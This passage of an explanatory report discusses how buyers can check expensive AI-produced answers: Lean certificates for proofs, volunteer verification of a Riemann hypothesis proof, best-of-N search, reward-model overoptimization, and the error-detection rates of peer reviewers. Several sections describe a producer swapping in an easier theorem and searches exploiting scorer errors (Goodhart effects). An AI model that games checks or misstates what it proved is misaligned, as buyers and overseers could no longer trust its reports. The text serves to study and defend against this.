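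The kernel doesn't check whether the theorem is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog about mathematics in Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is 3 or more. Lean's natural numbers include zero. Someone who copies the textbook formula using the usual symbol for the natural numbers has therefore written a false statement, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

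That slip would do no lasting harm, since Lean would accept no proof of it. A slip that turns a hard theorem into an easy one is worse, because Lean will accept a proof of the easy one. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* warns that anyone can write down an unrelated statement and name it TheRiemannHypothesis, or change what a number means in Lean. An author can also add a false axiom or tell Lean to skip part of a proof, but a single command exposes both by listing everything the proof assumes.

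Even a correct formal statement may answer a different question from the one the buyer wanted answered. In OpenAI's proof, a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The official wording of the prize problem allows this, but someone who wanted to know about a fluid with no outside force would still have no answer.

The work needed to check that a theorem is stated correctly varies enormously. The Riemann hypothesis takes one line to state in Mathlib, using definitions that experts have already checked. The Hodge conjecture, another Millennium Prize problem, needed more than 10,000 lines of new definitions just to state when Xena looked at it in November. The AI company Axiom has proved the classification of finite simple groups, which has one of the longest proofs in mathematics, and its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions that an AI wrote. Xena knew of nobody who had checked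 them all. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof works, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false.

Learning to check a formalisation is easier for ordinary papers. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, says that about ten hours of classes were enough to check confidently that AI had correctly formalised the statements in Taylor's own papers. However, Taylor already knew what those papers were supposed to prove, which a buyer often doesn't know.

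### How volunteers checked the Riemann hypothesis in a day

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who worked with its Claude model, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the zeros of a function that governs how the prime numbers are spread out. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean. According to Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026), the AI's written draft was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge hadn't published it. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof.

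The volunteers had to establish four things. First, they needed a correct statement, and Mathlib already had one that specialists in number theory and Lean had vetted. Second, the code had to compile, meaning Lean could process all of it without errors. Dozens of people ran it and produced the same exported proof file.

They then had to make sure that the code proved exactly that statement. They put Mathlib's version in a separate file that used nothing from Alpöge's code, and two independent programs compared it with the theorem at the end of the proof. This step matters most when a producer might be trying to pass off an easier theorem, because a person reading the producer's files can miss a changed definition.

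Last, they had to rule out a mistake in Lean itself, which has had at least one bug that could let a false proof through. Several programs, written by different people in different programming languages, checked the exported proof. Two of these checkers come with a proof that they can't accept a false theorem, provided ordinary set theory is sound. The exported file contains no runnable code, so nothing hidden in the original could interfere with the checkers.

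*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports how long some checks of the proof took. One independent checker took 28 minutes on a machine running 80 threads, and another took just over three minutes on 64 threads. Renting such a machine for an hour costs a few dollars. Older versions of two checkers declined the proof because it used a feature they didn't support, and five of the 175,187 files hit a time limit in another checker but passed once Sutherland raised it. A buyer who saw only "declined" or "timeout" might have thrown away a correct proof, so it is worth finding out why a checker failed before taking the failure as evidence against the proof.

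The check was this quick partly because people had already done the expensive work of writing and vetting Mathlib's definitions. A company that buys a theorem about its own compression routine would have to pay people to write and vet the definitions it needs.

### What the October release left unchecked

OpenAI's release of 6 October is more typical of what a buyer would face. Four days later, Leech and colleagues found that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the originals. By 12 November, Xena put the share of papers with some Lean code at around 45%. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that had code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. If the same proportion holds for all the papers with code, about 39% of the papers in the release have a formal version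 of their main result.

One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a later corollary. Avigad and colleagues also found that many written versions differ from their formal versions in subtle or significant ways. A reader who relies on a written theorem because the paper "has a Lean proof" may therefore be relying on something no machine has checked. The safe practice is to act only on the formal statement, translated back into ordinary language by someone who can read it.

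OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), one had a sign error and the other two used a construction that depended on it. None of the three had Lean code. By 10 October another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. The total of 17, or 2.4%, is a minimum, because few of the papers can have had a careful reader in four days.

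The withdrawals also show why a buyer can't always check one answer by itself. A 62-page proof in the release, which settles whether any method can decide if an equation has a solution in fractions, depends on two other new results released with it. Nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers independently had a 5% chance of a serious fault, there would be a 14% chance that at least one had such a fault. A buyer should ask for a certificate that covers everything the answer depends on, back to results that people already trust.

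### When experts have to read the proof

Without a certificate, the buyer needs people to read the answer, and First Proof gives some idea of what such readers find. Its organisers chose problems from mathematicians' own research whose solutions were unpublished, so that an AI system couldn't look up the answers. In the first round (*First Proof*, 2026), they posted ten problems with encrypted answers and didn't set up formal grading. The second round (*First Proof Second Batch*, 2026) was a proper benchmark and tested four systems: ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and three that academic teams had built around publicly available models.

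*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey written partly by people who worked on one of the systems, reports that for seven of the ten problems, at least one system produced a proof that the referees rated "essentially flawless" or in need of only minor revisions. It was not necessarily the same system each time. A buyer with access to all four systems would still have needed the referees to identify the good proofs.

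A stricter count is less encouraging. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used the reports of the two or three mathematicians who refereed each proof. It left out the system with the most errors, which left 16 proofs. Three were correct, and the referees had found 24 errors in the other 13. Both counts can be right, because a proof that needs minor revisions still has an error. Suppose a buyer who would accept only a correct proof tested these 16 with the check from the scan company's first example, which finds 80% of faulty answers and rejects 10% of good ones. About half of the proofs that passed would be flawed.

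A buyer should tell the referees beforehand what counts as a failure, because that depends on how the buyer will use the proof. A small gap that an expert knows how to fill is tolerable if the buyer will use only the final theorem, but not if the buyer plans to turn each step of the proof into software.

Reading bad proofs also takes up experts' time, even when the experts correctly reject them. The third round, released on 14 October 2026, gave each of five systems 24 hours to work on ten problems without human help. *From Solvers to Research* points out that this round made the burden of reading wrong proofs part of the evaluation. A buyer could do the same by charging the producer for the time spent on each rejected answer.

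### Making the producer supply a certificate

The simplest way to get a certificate is to order it with the answer and pay only when it passes. The order should include the formal statement, in a file that the buyer or an independent expert has approved before the work begins. The comparison programs from the Riemann check can then confirm that the producer proved exactly that statement, and not an easier one it switched to after getting stuck.

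Certificates used to take far too much work to be a practical way to check an answer. Hales recalls that formalising the proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Taylor and a colleague started in February and had two of their papers in Lean within a month, and more than a dozen mathematicians in their field have since done the same. Willison (2026) also describes ten proofs that OpenAI released in August, all with Lean versions. The company reported spending less than $2,000 on each at list prices, but didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

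A certificate's size can still be a problem. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician and Lean expert, to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat, his computer ran out of memory. The company had to lend him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory before he could compile them. A buyer should ask for the certificate in a form that it can run.

AI-written certificates are also often useful only for showing that a theorem is true. Avigad and colleagues describe how the team formalising a result on packing spheres in eight dimensions found it easier to discard an AI's code and start again than to clean it up. This matters much less to a buyer who only needs to know whether a proof is right than to people who want to build on it.

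The budget formula puts a limit on what a certificate is worth. With the best amount of reading, the scan company's total expected cost was $12,600. A certificate that removed all doubt about the written argument would be worth up to that much, or $11,600 if an expert needed a day to confirm the formal statement. If the faults were subtler and k were 0.1, the limit would rise to $46,900. Certificates are worth most for long and difficult arguments, where reading is slowest.

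Usually the producer should make the certificate and include its cost in the price. It has the model and the intermediate work, and it only has to formalise the answer once, however many people rely on it. A producer that pays for certificates also has less reason to release doubtful answers and leave readers to find the mistakes. The buyer should still pay for the expert who confirms the statement, because an expert paid by the producer has a reason to be lenient. The argument for making the producer pay for the certificate is strongest when the answer is free and thousands of people might use it, as with the October release, because no single reader then has a good reason to pay for one.

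The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, based at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, came to a similar view in *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), after more than 600 mathematicians replied to its survey. It would prefer AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that nobody else can use. If they go on, and no person yet understands a result, it asks them to

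- formalise the proof as far as possible, with a separate file that states the theorem, and say clearly what remains informal
- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
- report how many problems of similar difficulty the model tried and failed to solve
- write the proof up in the style of a normal paper and credit earlier work
- put the results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls
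- help pay for people to understand the results, without directing how they do it.

The number of failures is especially useful to a buyer, who needs it to estimate the base rate and the cost per success. OpenAI says it drew on these recommendations in October. It gave the number of problems attempted and the average compute used per result, and promised to fund workshops. But it published prompts and summaries of the reasoning for only ten results, and put the papers in its own repository while it looked for alternatives.

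Terence Tao is one of 25 Fields medalists who signed *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). He warns that AI is solving problems faster than people can understand the proofs, according to Radar Digital's *Terence Tao warns of mathematics crisis with AI*. Whether AI also produces proofs faster than people can verify them depends on how many come with certificates. About 400 of the October papers had no Lean code. If a specialist spent ten days on each at $1,000 a day, reading them would cost $4 million, equal to the highest estimate of the computing cost for the entire release.

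In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) argue that certificates won't solve this. They say mathematicians come to believe a theorem by reading, criticising and using it, and that too many unreadable proofs leave them without enough attention to do so. They also object that a machine check depends on the right specification and leads to a regress, since something has to check the checker. The specification problem is real, as the 38 misstated theorems show. The regress is less worrying now that independent checkers can go through a 17-million-line proof in minutes and get the same result.

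Their point about attention is stronger when the buyer needs more than a yes or no. Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that people who lack understanding can't work out what they need to know. The scan company could pay for a flawless Lean proof that its routine preserves every pixel, and learn only later that the hospital also needed the labels linking each scan to a patient. The company might have found this out by spending an hour with someone who works with the files before it wrote down its claim.

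## Allowing for how widely the model searched

The scan company should also ask its provider how many routines it threw away. Suppose the $6,000 paid for 1,000 candidates, and the provider tested each one on a set of sample scans and delivered one that restored every sample exactly. That result is much weaker evidence that the model usually gets this kind of problem right than a pass on the first attempt would be. Even if all 1,000 candidates were faulty, a test that misses one faulty routine in 100 would almost certainly have passed at least one.

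Either way, the company would learn nothing by running the same samples again, because the provider picked the routine for passing them.

### Searching with a filter

Suppose 1% of candidates are right, and the producer's filter passes all the right ones and 1% of the wrong ones. Of 10,000 candidates, 100 right ones and 99 wrong ones pass, so an accepted answer is right about half the time. The p in the budget formula is therefore about 50%, even though the filter's detection rate is 99%. If only 0.1% of wrong candidates passed, about 10 would get through, and an accepted answer would be right 91% of the time.

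More attempts don't change these percentages. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that the probability of ending up with a right answer after N attempts is

(a/s) · (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Here s is the probability that a candidate passes, and a is the probability that it is right and passes. The part in the larger brackets is the probability that at least one candidate passes, which approaches 100% as N grows. The fraction a/s is the probability that an accepted answer is right, and N doesn't appear in it.

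| Attempts | Something passes (1% false passes) | Buyer gets a right answer | Something passes (0.1% false passes) | Buyer gets a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 100 | 87% | 44% | 67% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 91% |

The fraction of accepted answers that are right stays constant only for a single question. Suppose half of a provider's questions are easy, with 50% of candidate answers right, and half are hard, with only 0.1% right. If the check passes 1% of wrong answers, an answer accepted on the first attempt is right 97% of the time. An answer accepted after 20 rejections is right only 9% of the time, because the question is almost certainly a hard one.

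Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this pattern in short programming problems. On one set of problems, each model wrote at least 200 programs per problem. The problems' original tests filtered these programs, and a much larger set of hidden tests showed which of the accepted programs were right. One incorrect program converted decimals to whole numbers but passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

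Stroebl and colleagues then counted each right program as a gain of 1 and each false pass as a loss. When the loss was 4, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they compared, even if computing was free. When the loss was large enough, it was best not to try at all. When it was small, the best number was much higher for some models than for others, and they couldn't explain why.

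They also found that, among programs that pass the filter, a weak model's are wrong more often than a strong model's. Iyengar instead measured the share of wrong programs that pass, and found that it rises with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Both can be true because a weak model writes more wrong programs to begin with. If a strong model gets 90 programs in 100 right and 31% of its mistakes pass, about 3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model gets 10 right and 1.5% of its mistakes pass, about 12% are wrong. But the filter's detection rate is 98.5% for the weak model and only 69% for the strong one, so a buyer who measured a filter on an older model's mistakes should measure it again before relying on it for a newer model.

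### Keeping the highest score

Many answers vary in quality rather than being simply right or wrong, so the producer scores the candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), the highest of 100 scores averages about 2.5 and the highest of 10,000 about 3.9. If the correlation between score and true quality is 0.5, the chosen answer's true quality averages only half as far above the mean, about 1.25 standard deviations with 100 candidates and 1.9 with 10,000.

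For example, suppose the scan company's provider ranks routines by how much space they save on the samples. The average saving is 30%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Most of that spread comes from how well each routine happens to suit the samples. The true savings have a standard deviation of 2 points, which makes the correlation between measured and true savings 0.5.

| Candidates | Pick's saving on the samples | Pick's expected saving on other scans |
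|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 40% | 32.5% |
| 10,000 | 45% | 33.9% |

Only a quarter of the pick's apparent advantage in percentage points is real, because the true savings also vary less than the measured ones. Searching 10,000 candidates instead of 100 raises the pick's measured saving by about 5 points and its true saving by about 1.3.

Decision analysts call this gap the optimizer's curse. It arises even if each estimate is correct on average, because the top-ranked candidate is more likely than the others to have been overestimated. With only three options, the expected gap is 0.85 standard deviations of the estimation error if all three are equally good, and 0.54 if their true values are one standard deviation apart. These figures come from *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse" (Smith and Winkler, 2007), which fixes a simulation error that had put the second figure at 0.22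 in the original paper.

The top candidate is still the best choice as long as the errors are similar for all candidates. But the buyer shouldn't believe its score, and can either reduce it towards the average, as in the table's last column, or measure the candidate again on new data.

When answers are either right or wrong, a high-scoring answer may still be more likely wrong than right if few of the candidates are right. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the search as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. Wrong answers often outnumber right ones, which gives them more chances at a high score. If 1% of candidates are right, and right answers score one standard deviation higher on average, the top scorer is right about 8% of the time among 100 candidates and about 24% of the time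 among 10,000.

### When a wider search makes the pick worse

In these examples, a wider search always improves the pick, if only a little. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) showed in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that it can also make the pick worse. They studied reward models, which score a text by how much people would like it. Human ratings are expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people's true judgement. They trained smaller models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, to imitate it from 90,000 comparisons between pairs of texts.

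They then generated up to 60,000 replies to a prompt and kept the one that a small model scored highest. As the number of replies grew, the large model's score for the chosen reply rose at first and then fell. The best-fitting formula was d(α − βd), where d is the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n, n is the number of replies, and α and β depend on the small model. They chose it using searches of up to 1,000 replies, and it correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. The decline is slow because d rises only from 2.4 to 3.2 between 1,000 and 60,000 replies. Results were better when the small model was larger or had more training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a similar design with a 70-billion-parameter model as the standard. A formula that includes the amount of training data explained 97–99% of the variation in its results.

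Gao and colleagues pointed out that ordinary noise can't explain the fall in true quality. If quality and errors were independent and both followed bell curves, true quality would keep rising with the score. So either the errors have a different distribution or they depend on the answer.

The errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but far more common than on a bell curve. Suppose a bug in the provider's test program makes one routine in 10,000 appear to save 99% of the space. A search of 100 routines has a 1% chance of including one, but a search of 100,000 will almost certainly include one, and the provider will pick it.

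Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a general version of this in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the required score rises, the expected quality of the candidates that pass falls back to that of a random candidate. This happens because a very high score is more likely to come from a huge error than from huge quality. If errors are light-tailed and quality has no upper limit, expected quality instead grows without limit. *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature* (2026) likewise finds that the result depends on how the tails of error and quality compare. In a field where a few candidates are enormously better than the rest, a very high score can therefore remain informative despite some large errors.

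*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) covers the case where quality has an upper limit. As the search widens, the pick keeps improving if the scorer's errors follow a bell curve, levels off if large errors are somewhat more common, and eventually returns to the average if the tails are heavy. If the worst candidates have the largest errors, the pick can end up worse than a random candidate, even with bell-curve errors. Little of this shows up in a scorer's average accuracy. With 64 candidates, the winner comes from the top 1% of the score distribution about half the time, and a fault that affects only those scores barely changes the average.

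It isn't clear how often this happens in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, though they doubt that real errors are independent of quality. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. A wider search rarely made the results worse, and only in programming. But an expensive answer can involve thousands of candidates, far more than 32. In their simulations, some heavy-tailed errors did no visible damage with up to 512 candidates, although the theory shows that they eventually would. A producer whose results improved up to 500 candidates therefore can't assume that 50,000 would improve them further.

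### Dividing the computing between producing and checking

A producer with a fixed budget can generate more candidate answers or check each one more carefully. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of using an AI model on mathematics problems. One used the whole budget to generate solutions and kept the most common answer. The other generated fewer solutions, had the model check each one several times, and kept the one that the checks rated highest on average.

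Voting worked better than checking when computing was limited. With an 8-billion-parameter model, checking needed eight times as much computing to match voting, and 128 times as much to beat it by 3.8%. Checking helped more on harder competition problems, where it nearly doubled the success rate but took 256 times as much computing. The best number of solutions grew as the amount of computing to the power 0.57, and the best number of checks per solution grew as the same amount to the power 0.39. With ten times as much computing, the best split should therefore have about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many checks of each one.

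Iyengar tested several fixed rules, including an adaptation of this one, on existing data from seven benchmarks. Each rule fell at least 2.5 percentage points short of the best split in hindsight in at least one setting. The adapted rule lost 12 points on one set of problems because, at small budgets, it selected a model too expensive to run even once. That loss reflects the adaptation more than the original finding. Iyengar's own method first tests the models and filters on a small set of problems with known answers, then uses the results to plan the budget. It came within 0.8 points of the best split in every setting. Iyengar counts no answer and a wrong answer as equally bad, so a buyer who would lose $2 million on a wrong answer should want a stricter filter than the one in these plans.

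*NOVA* points out that the best split also depends on how good the ranking is. If the ranking nearly always puts a right answer first when the candidates include one, the producer should generate many candidates and check only the top few. If the ranking is no better than chance, the producer gains nothing by generating candidates that nobody will check.

*Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci, 2026) works out the best policy when the ranking is known and the final check is always correct. Under that policy, the producer checks a candidate only if its probability of being right is above a threshold, which depends on the two costs and on how well the scores separate good candidates from bad.

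Suppose it costs $100 to produce and score a candidate and $1,000 to check one. One candidate in ten scores high and has a 30% chance of being right, while each of the others has a 1% chance. The threshold is then 15%, so the producer should check only the high scorers, at an expected cost of about $6,700 per right answer. Checking every candidate would raise the cost per right answer to about $28,000.

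Dughmi and colleagues also give a method for when these probabilities are unknown, which gradually widens the search and checks the top-ranked candidates first. On problems that had at least one right candidate, it cost 2.9 times less than the best fixed policy in mathematics and 5.5 times less in programming. Their proof guarantees only that the method costs at most 154 times the ideal. The proof assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right, and this assumption fails when errors have heavy tails. They show that some assumption linking scores to correctness is unavoidable.

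*NOVA* also calculates how strict a filter has to be. If 1% of candidates are right and a buyer will tolerate one wrong answer in every ten accepted, the filter can pass at most about 0.11% of wrong candidates. If only 0.1% are right, the limit falls to 0.011%. So if doubling the work spent on each candidate halves the false passes, that work must grow tenfold when right answers become ten times rarer. A filter that works well on routine problems may be too weak for the hard problems on which people spend the most.

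### When more computing lowers the error rate

An answer can still contain errors that a separate check could find, even if a large bill paid for the model to correct its work rather than to produce more candidates. A model can reread its argument, run its code and repair what fails, and the result may have fewer errors than a first draft. The experiment by Xu and colleagues with a supervised coding agent gives this some support, since higher spending went with higher accuracy on hard tasks. But when Singhi and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, a model trained to reconsider its work as it reasons, separate checks of its finished solutions still added 2.5% to the best result from voting, at 16 times the computing.

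Extra computing lowers the error rate if it can distinguish right answers from the wrong ones that have survived so far. Using verdicts from eight AI judges on answers to two sets of questions, Iyengar compared asking one randomly chosen judge with taking the majority of nine such calls. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls raised the success rate by 1.2 percentage points with 4 candidate answers and by 4.8 points with 64. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, they made almost no difference, changing the rate by between −0.3 and +0.1 points.

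The difference comes from how many judges accept a typical wrong answer. If each call has a 30% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority vote of nine calls lowers that to about 10%. If each has a 70% chance, the vote raises it to about 90%. On MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Iyengar shows that with many candidates, extra calls make an accepted answer less reliable if they multiply the acceptance rate of wrong answers by more than that of right answers. On MATH-500, the factors were 1.05 for wrong answers and 1.03 for right ones. On GPQA, they were 0.75 and 1.07.

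A model that runs its code and sees an error message gets new information. If it only rereads its argument, with the same misunderstanding that produced the mistake, it may just become more confident. Checking a proof with Lean's kernel is the best case, because the kernel accepts practically no false proofs.

A buyer can find out which case applies by asking for results at two levels of spending on questions with known answers. If a smaller share of the delivered answers is wrong at the higher level, the extra computing is correcting mistakes. If the share is the same but more questions get an answer, the extra computing is only producing more attempts.

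### What to ask the producer for

The buyer should ask how many attempts the producer made, including abandoned runs and any choices people made. Without this number, the buyer can't tell whether a routine that saves 40% is typical or the luckiest of 100.

The buyer also needs to know the rule used to select the answer. *The random analyst* (2026) examines several, including one where an analyst goes through candidates in order and reports the first whose figure crosses a threshold. If every candidate is in fact average and the threshold is two standard deviations above average, the analyst will, on average, try about 44 candidates and report a figure about 2.4 standard deviations too high. Picking the best of 100 would exaggerate only slightly more. Selecting on a different measure from the one reported reduces the bias but may not remove it, because even a very weak link between the two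 can matter if the search is large enough, though in the simplest model it would have to be enormous.

The discarded candidates are also useful, even if the buyer has only their scores and final answers. The spread of scores helps the buyer decide how far to reduce the winner's score, and a few scores far above the rest suggest heavy-tailed errors or a bug. If four candidates passed the filter but gave three different answers to a question with only one right answer, at least two of the four are wrong, so the buyer learns that the filter lets some wrong answers through.

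Finally, the buyer should insist on a check that the search never used. The producer can't afford to have a specialist check each of 1,000 candidates, but the buyer needs a specialist to check only the one delivered. In the example where half the accepted answers are right, a second check that passes all right answers and 1% of wrong ones would raise that share to 99%, provided its mistakes are unrelated to the filter's. But if it misses the same faults as the filter, the share stays at half.

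The scan company could hold back some scans from every type of scanner and test the chosen routine on them. The test would show whether the routine loses pixels, and how much space it saves, on files the provider never had. If the provider sees the results and revises the routine until it passes, those scans have become part of the search, and the company will need new ones.

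## What expert review and replication cost and catch

The scan company assumed in its budget that its specialist has a 39% chance of finding a hidden fault on each day of reading. Science has the longest record of people checking other people's costly work, so it gives some idea of whether that figure is reasonable. Scientists check each other's work by reading it before a journal publishes it and, much less often, by repeating it.

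### Planting errors for reviewers to find

In peer review, a journal asks a few researchers in the field to read a manuscript, list its problems and recommend whether to publish it. Normally nobody knows how many problems a manuscript contains, so two experiments at the BMJ, a medical journal, added errors on purpose. Godlee and colleagues (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. None found more than five, and 16% found none. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports changed the number found.

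In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), Schroter, Black and colleagues tested 607 reviewers using three papers, each with nine major and five minor planted errors. The fraction of planted errors found gives a detection rate for one reading by one reviewer.

| Test paper | Major errors planted | Found on average | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | 8 | 2 | 25% |
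| Schroter and colleagues, paper 1 | 9 | 2.58 | 29% |
| Schroter and colleagues, paper 2 | 9 | 2.71 | 30% |
| Schroter and colleagues, paper 3 | 9 | 3.0 | 33% |

These rates may slightly understate reviewers' ability to spot errors. Someone who has found two fatal errors has little reason to list the other seven, so the chance of noticing an error that stands alone could be higher. But reviewers sometimes miss basic problems. *Perceptions of Conflict of Interest Disclosures among Peer Reviewers* describes a study in which 68% of reviewers didn't notice that the results in a made-up manuscript failed to support its conclusions.

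Reviewers find some errors much more easily than others. In all three of Schroter's papers, they most often caught biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection found it, compared with less than 40% of the others. A recommendation to accept may therefore mean only that the reviewer found fewer errors, so a buyer learns more from a list of what the reviewer checked.

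Extra reviewers also add less when some errors are harder to find than others. If each reviewer had a 30% chance of catching each error, nine independent reviewers would together miss only 4% of errors. If instead three of the nine errors are easy, with a 60% chance each, and six are hard, with a 15% chance each, one reviewer still finds 30% on average, but nine reviewers together miss about 15%, and almost all of the missed errors are hard ones.

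Reviewers also differ in thoroughness. Of Godlee's reviewers, 16% found nothing. If all of them had been equally thorough, we would expect that figure to be at most about 10%. A buyer who gets one clean report can't tell whether a careless reviewer wrote it.

Training helps reviewers catch slightly more errors. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, which summarises ten trials, reports that trained reviewers found an average of 3.25 errors out of nine (36%) and untrained reviewers 2.7 (30%), but rates this evidence as low-certainty. According to ASAPbio, a non-profit that works on scientific publishing, the benefit was no longer apparent six months later. Trained reviewers were also more likely to recommend rejection, but it isn't clear that this was an improvement. Every test manuscript was faulty, so the experiment couldn't measure false alarms.

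Choosing a different kind of reviewer may work better than training the same kind. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) combined two trials in which a journal added a statistician to the usual reviewers. The final manuscripts improved by 0.58 standard deviations, a fair-sized effect, but the scale measured how clearly and fully a paper described the research, not how good the research was. Giving reviewers a checklist didn't improve the manuscripts.

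### What a reading costs

*A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimates that researchers wrote about 21.8 million reviews for journals in 2020 and spent about 131 million hours on them, almost all of them unpaid. It values an American reviewer's time at $69.25 an hour, based on academic salaries, which makes the reviews by Americans alone worth $1.5 billion.

One American review costs about $416, assuming it takes six hours. The six-hour figure comes from surveys in which reviewers reported their own time, but reviewers in the BMJ training trial reported much less. Bruce and colleagues give 109 minutes for untrained reviewers and 117 for trained ones. At the same hourly rate, a review by an untrained reviewer cost about $126 and had a 30% chance of finding a given major error.

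In the budget formula, finding 30% of errors in 109 minutes gives a k of about 1.6 for an eight-hour day, three times the 0.5 that the scan company assumed. But a medical manuscript is short, and if the company's written argument takes three times as long to read, 0.5 looks about right for the first pass. The experiments give no evidence that the same reader would find the same share of the remaining errors on the second pass, or on day ten. Readers probably find the easy errors first, in which case k falls as they keep reading.

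### Knowing when to stop

In the Kansas Press Association's *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh of Georgia Tech, who studies how people work with automated systems, points out that people who make something generally know when it is done, or at least good enough. A checker has no such sign, because they don't know whether an error exists, where it might be or what it would look like. Finding one starts another round of correction and rechecking.

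Feigh compares this with airport security, where inspectors miss rare threats more often than common ones because they come to assume the rare ones aren't there. This is a problem for the budget formula, which treats k as separate from p. If people search less carefully when faults are rare, a better AI system lowers both, and the residual risk falls less than it would if only p changed.

The scan company could use the BMJ's method to decide when the review can stop. Before the specialist starts, a colleague could put ten mistakes that would matter into a copy of the written argument. The specialist should know that the mistakes are there, but not where. If the specialist reports being finished after finding three, the review is far from complete. If the specialist finds eight, the company has some reason to think that the review also caught most of the real faults.

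Ten planted mistakes give only a rough measure, since a reviewer who finds eight of ten might have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. The planted mistakes may also be easier to find than those that survived the provider's own filter. Even so, planting mistakes measures k for the company's own document and reader. It also gives the specialist something to find, which should help with the problem Feigh describes.

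### Why prose is slow to check

Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, argues that reviewers spend much of their time rebuilding a network the author already had in mind, made up of claims, the evidence for each, and the assumptions that connect them. To turn this network into a text that reads well, the author leaves out some assumptions that would be tedious to list, and may admit a limitation in one paragraph without mentioning it alongside the claim it weakens. Every reader then has to find the main claims, locate the evidence for each, guess the unstated assumptions, and check that the evidence supports the claims.

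Ma proposes that the author supply the network with the paper. This "blueprint" lists each claim, piece of evidence, assumption and definition separately, and connects them with labelled links such as "supports" and "contradicts". A reviewer can examine only what a given claim rests on, and can attach an objection exactly where it applies. Ma's prototype software also flags simple faults, such as a claim the author marked as supported that has no support linked to it.

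For the scan company, a blueprint might show that "the routine never loses a pixel" depends on every file's label giving the right image format. The specialist can't test that by reading, but could tell the company to ask the hospital. If the blueprint let the specialist find faults twice as fast, raising k from 0.5 to 1, the best reading time would fall from 10.6 days to 6, and the total expected cost from $12,600 to about $7,000. The company could therefore pay up to $5,600 for the blueprint.

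Nobody knows whether blueprints save close to that much time, and Ma calls the claim a hypothesis. An author can hide the hard part of an argument inside one large item, and can't list assumptions they haven't noticed. An AI system can also produce a plausible blueprint as easily as plausible prose. The case for a blueprint is strongest when many people will check the same answer, because the author does the work once and every reader benefits.

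### Repeating the work

Reading a paper can't reveal facts that are missing from it. For example, if a drug shrank tumours in one group of mice by luck, the paper may contain no mistakes. Finding out that the result was luck requires a replication, which repeats the study with new data.

The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers published between 2010 and 2012. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) explains why it completed only 50, from 23 papers. The team dropped 83 experiments after exchanges with the original authors, some of whom declined to share materials. It submitted plans for 97 of the remaining 110 to reviewers, who accepted 87, and it started 76 experiments.

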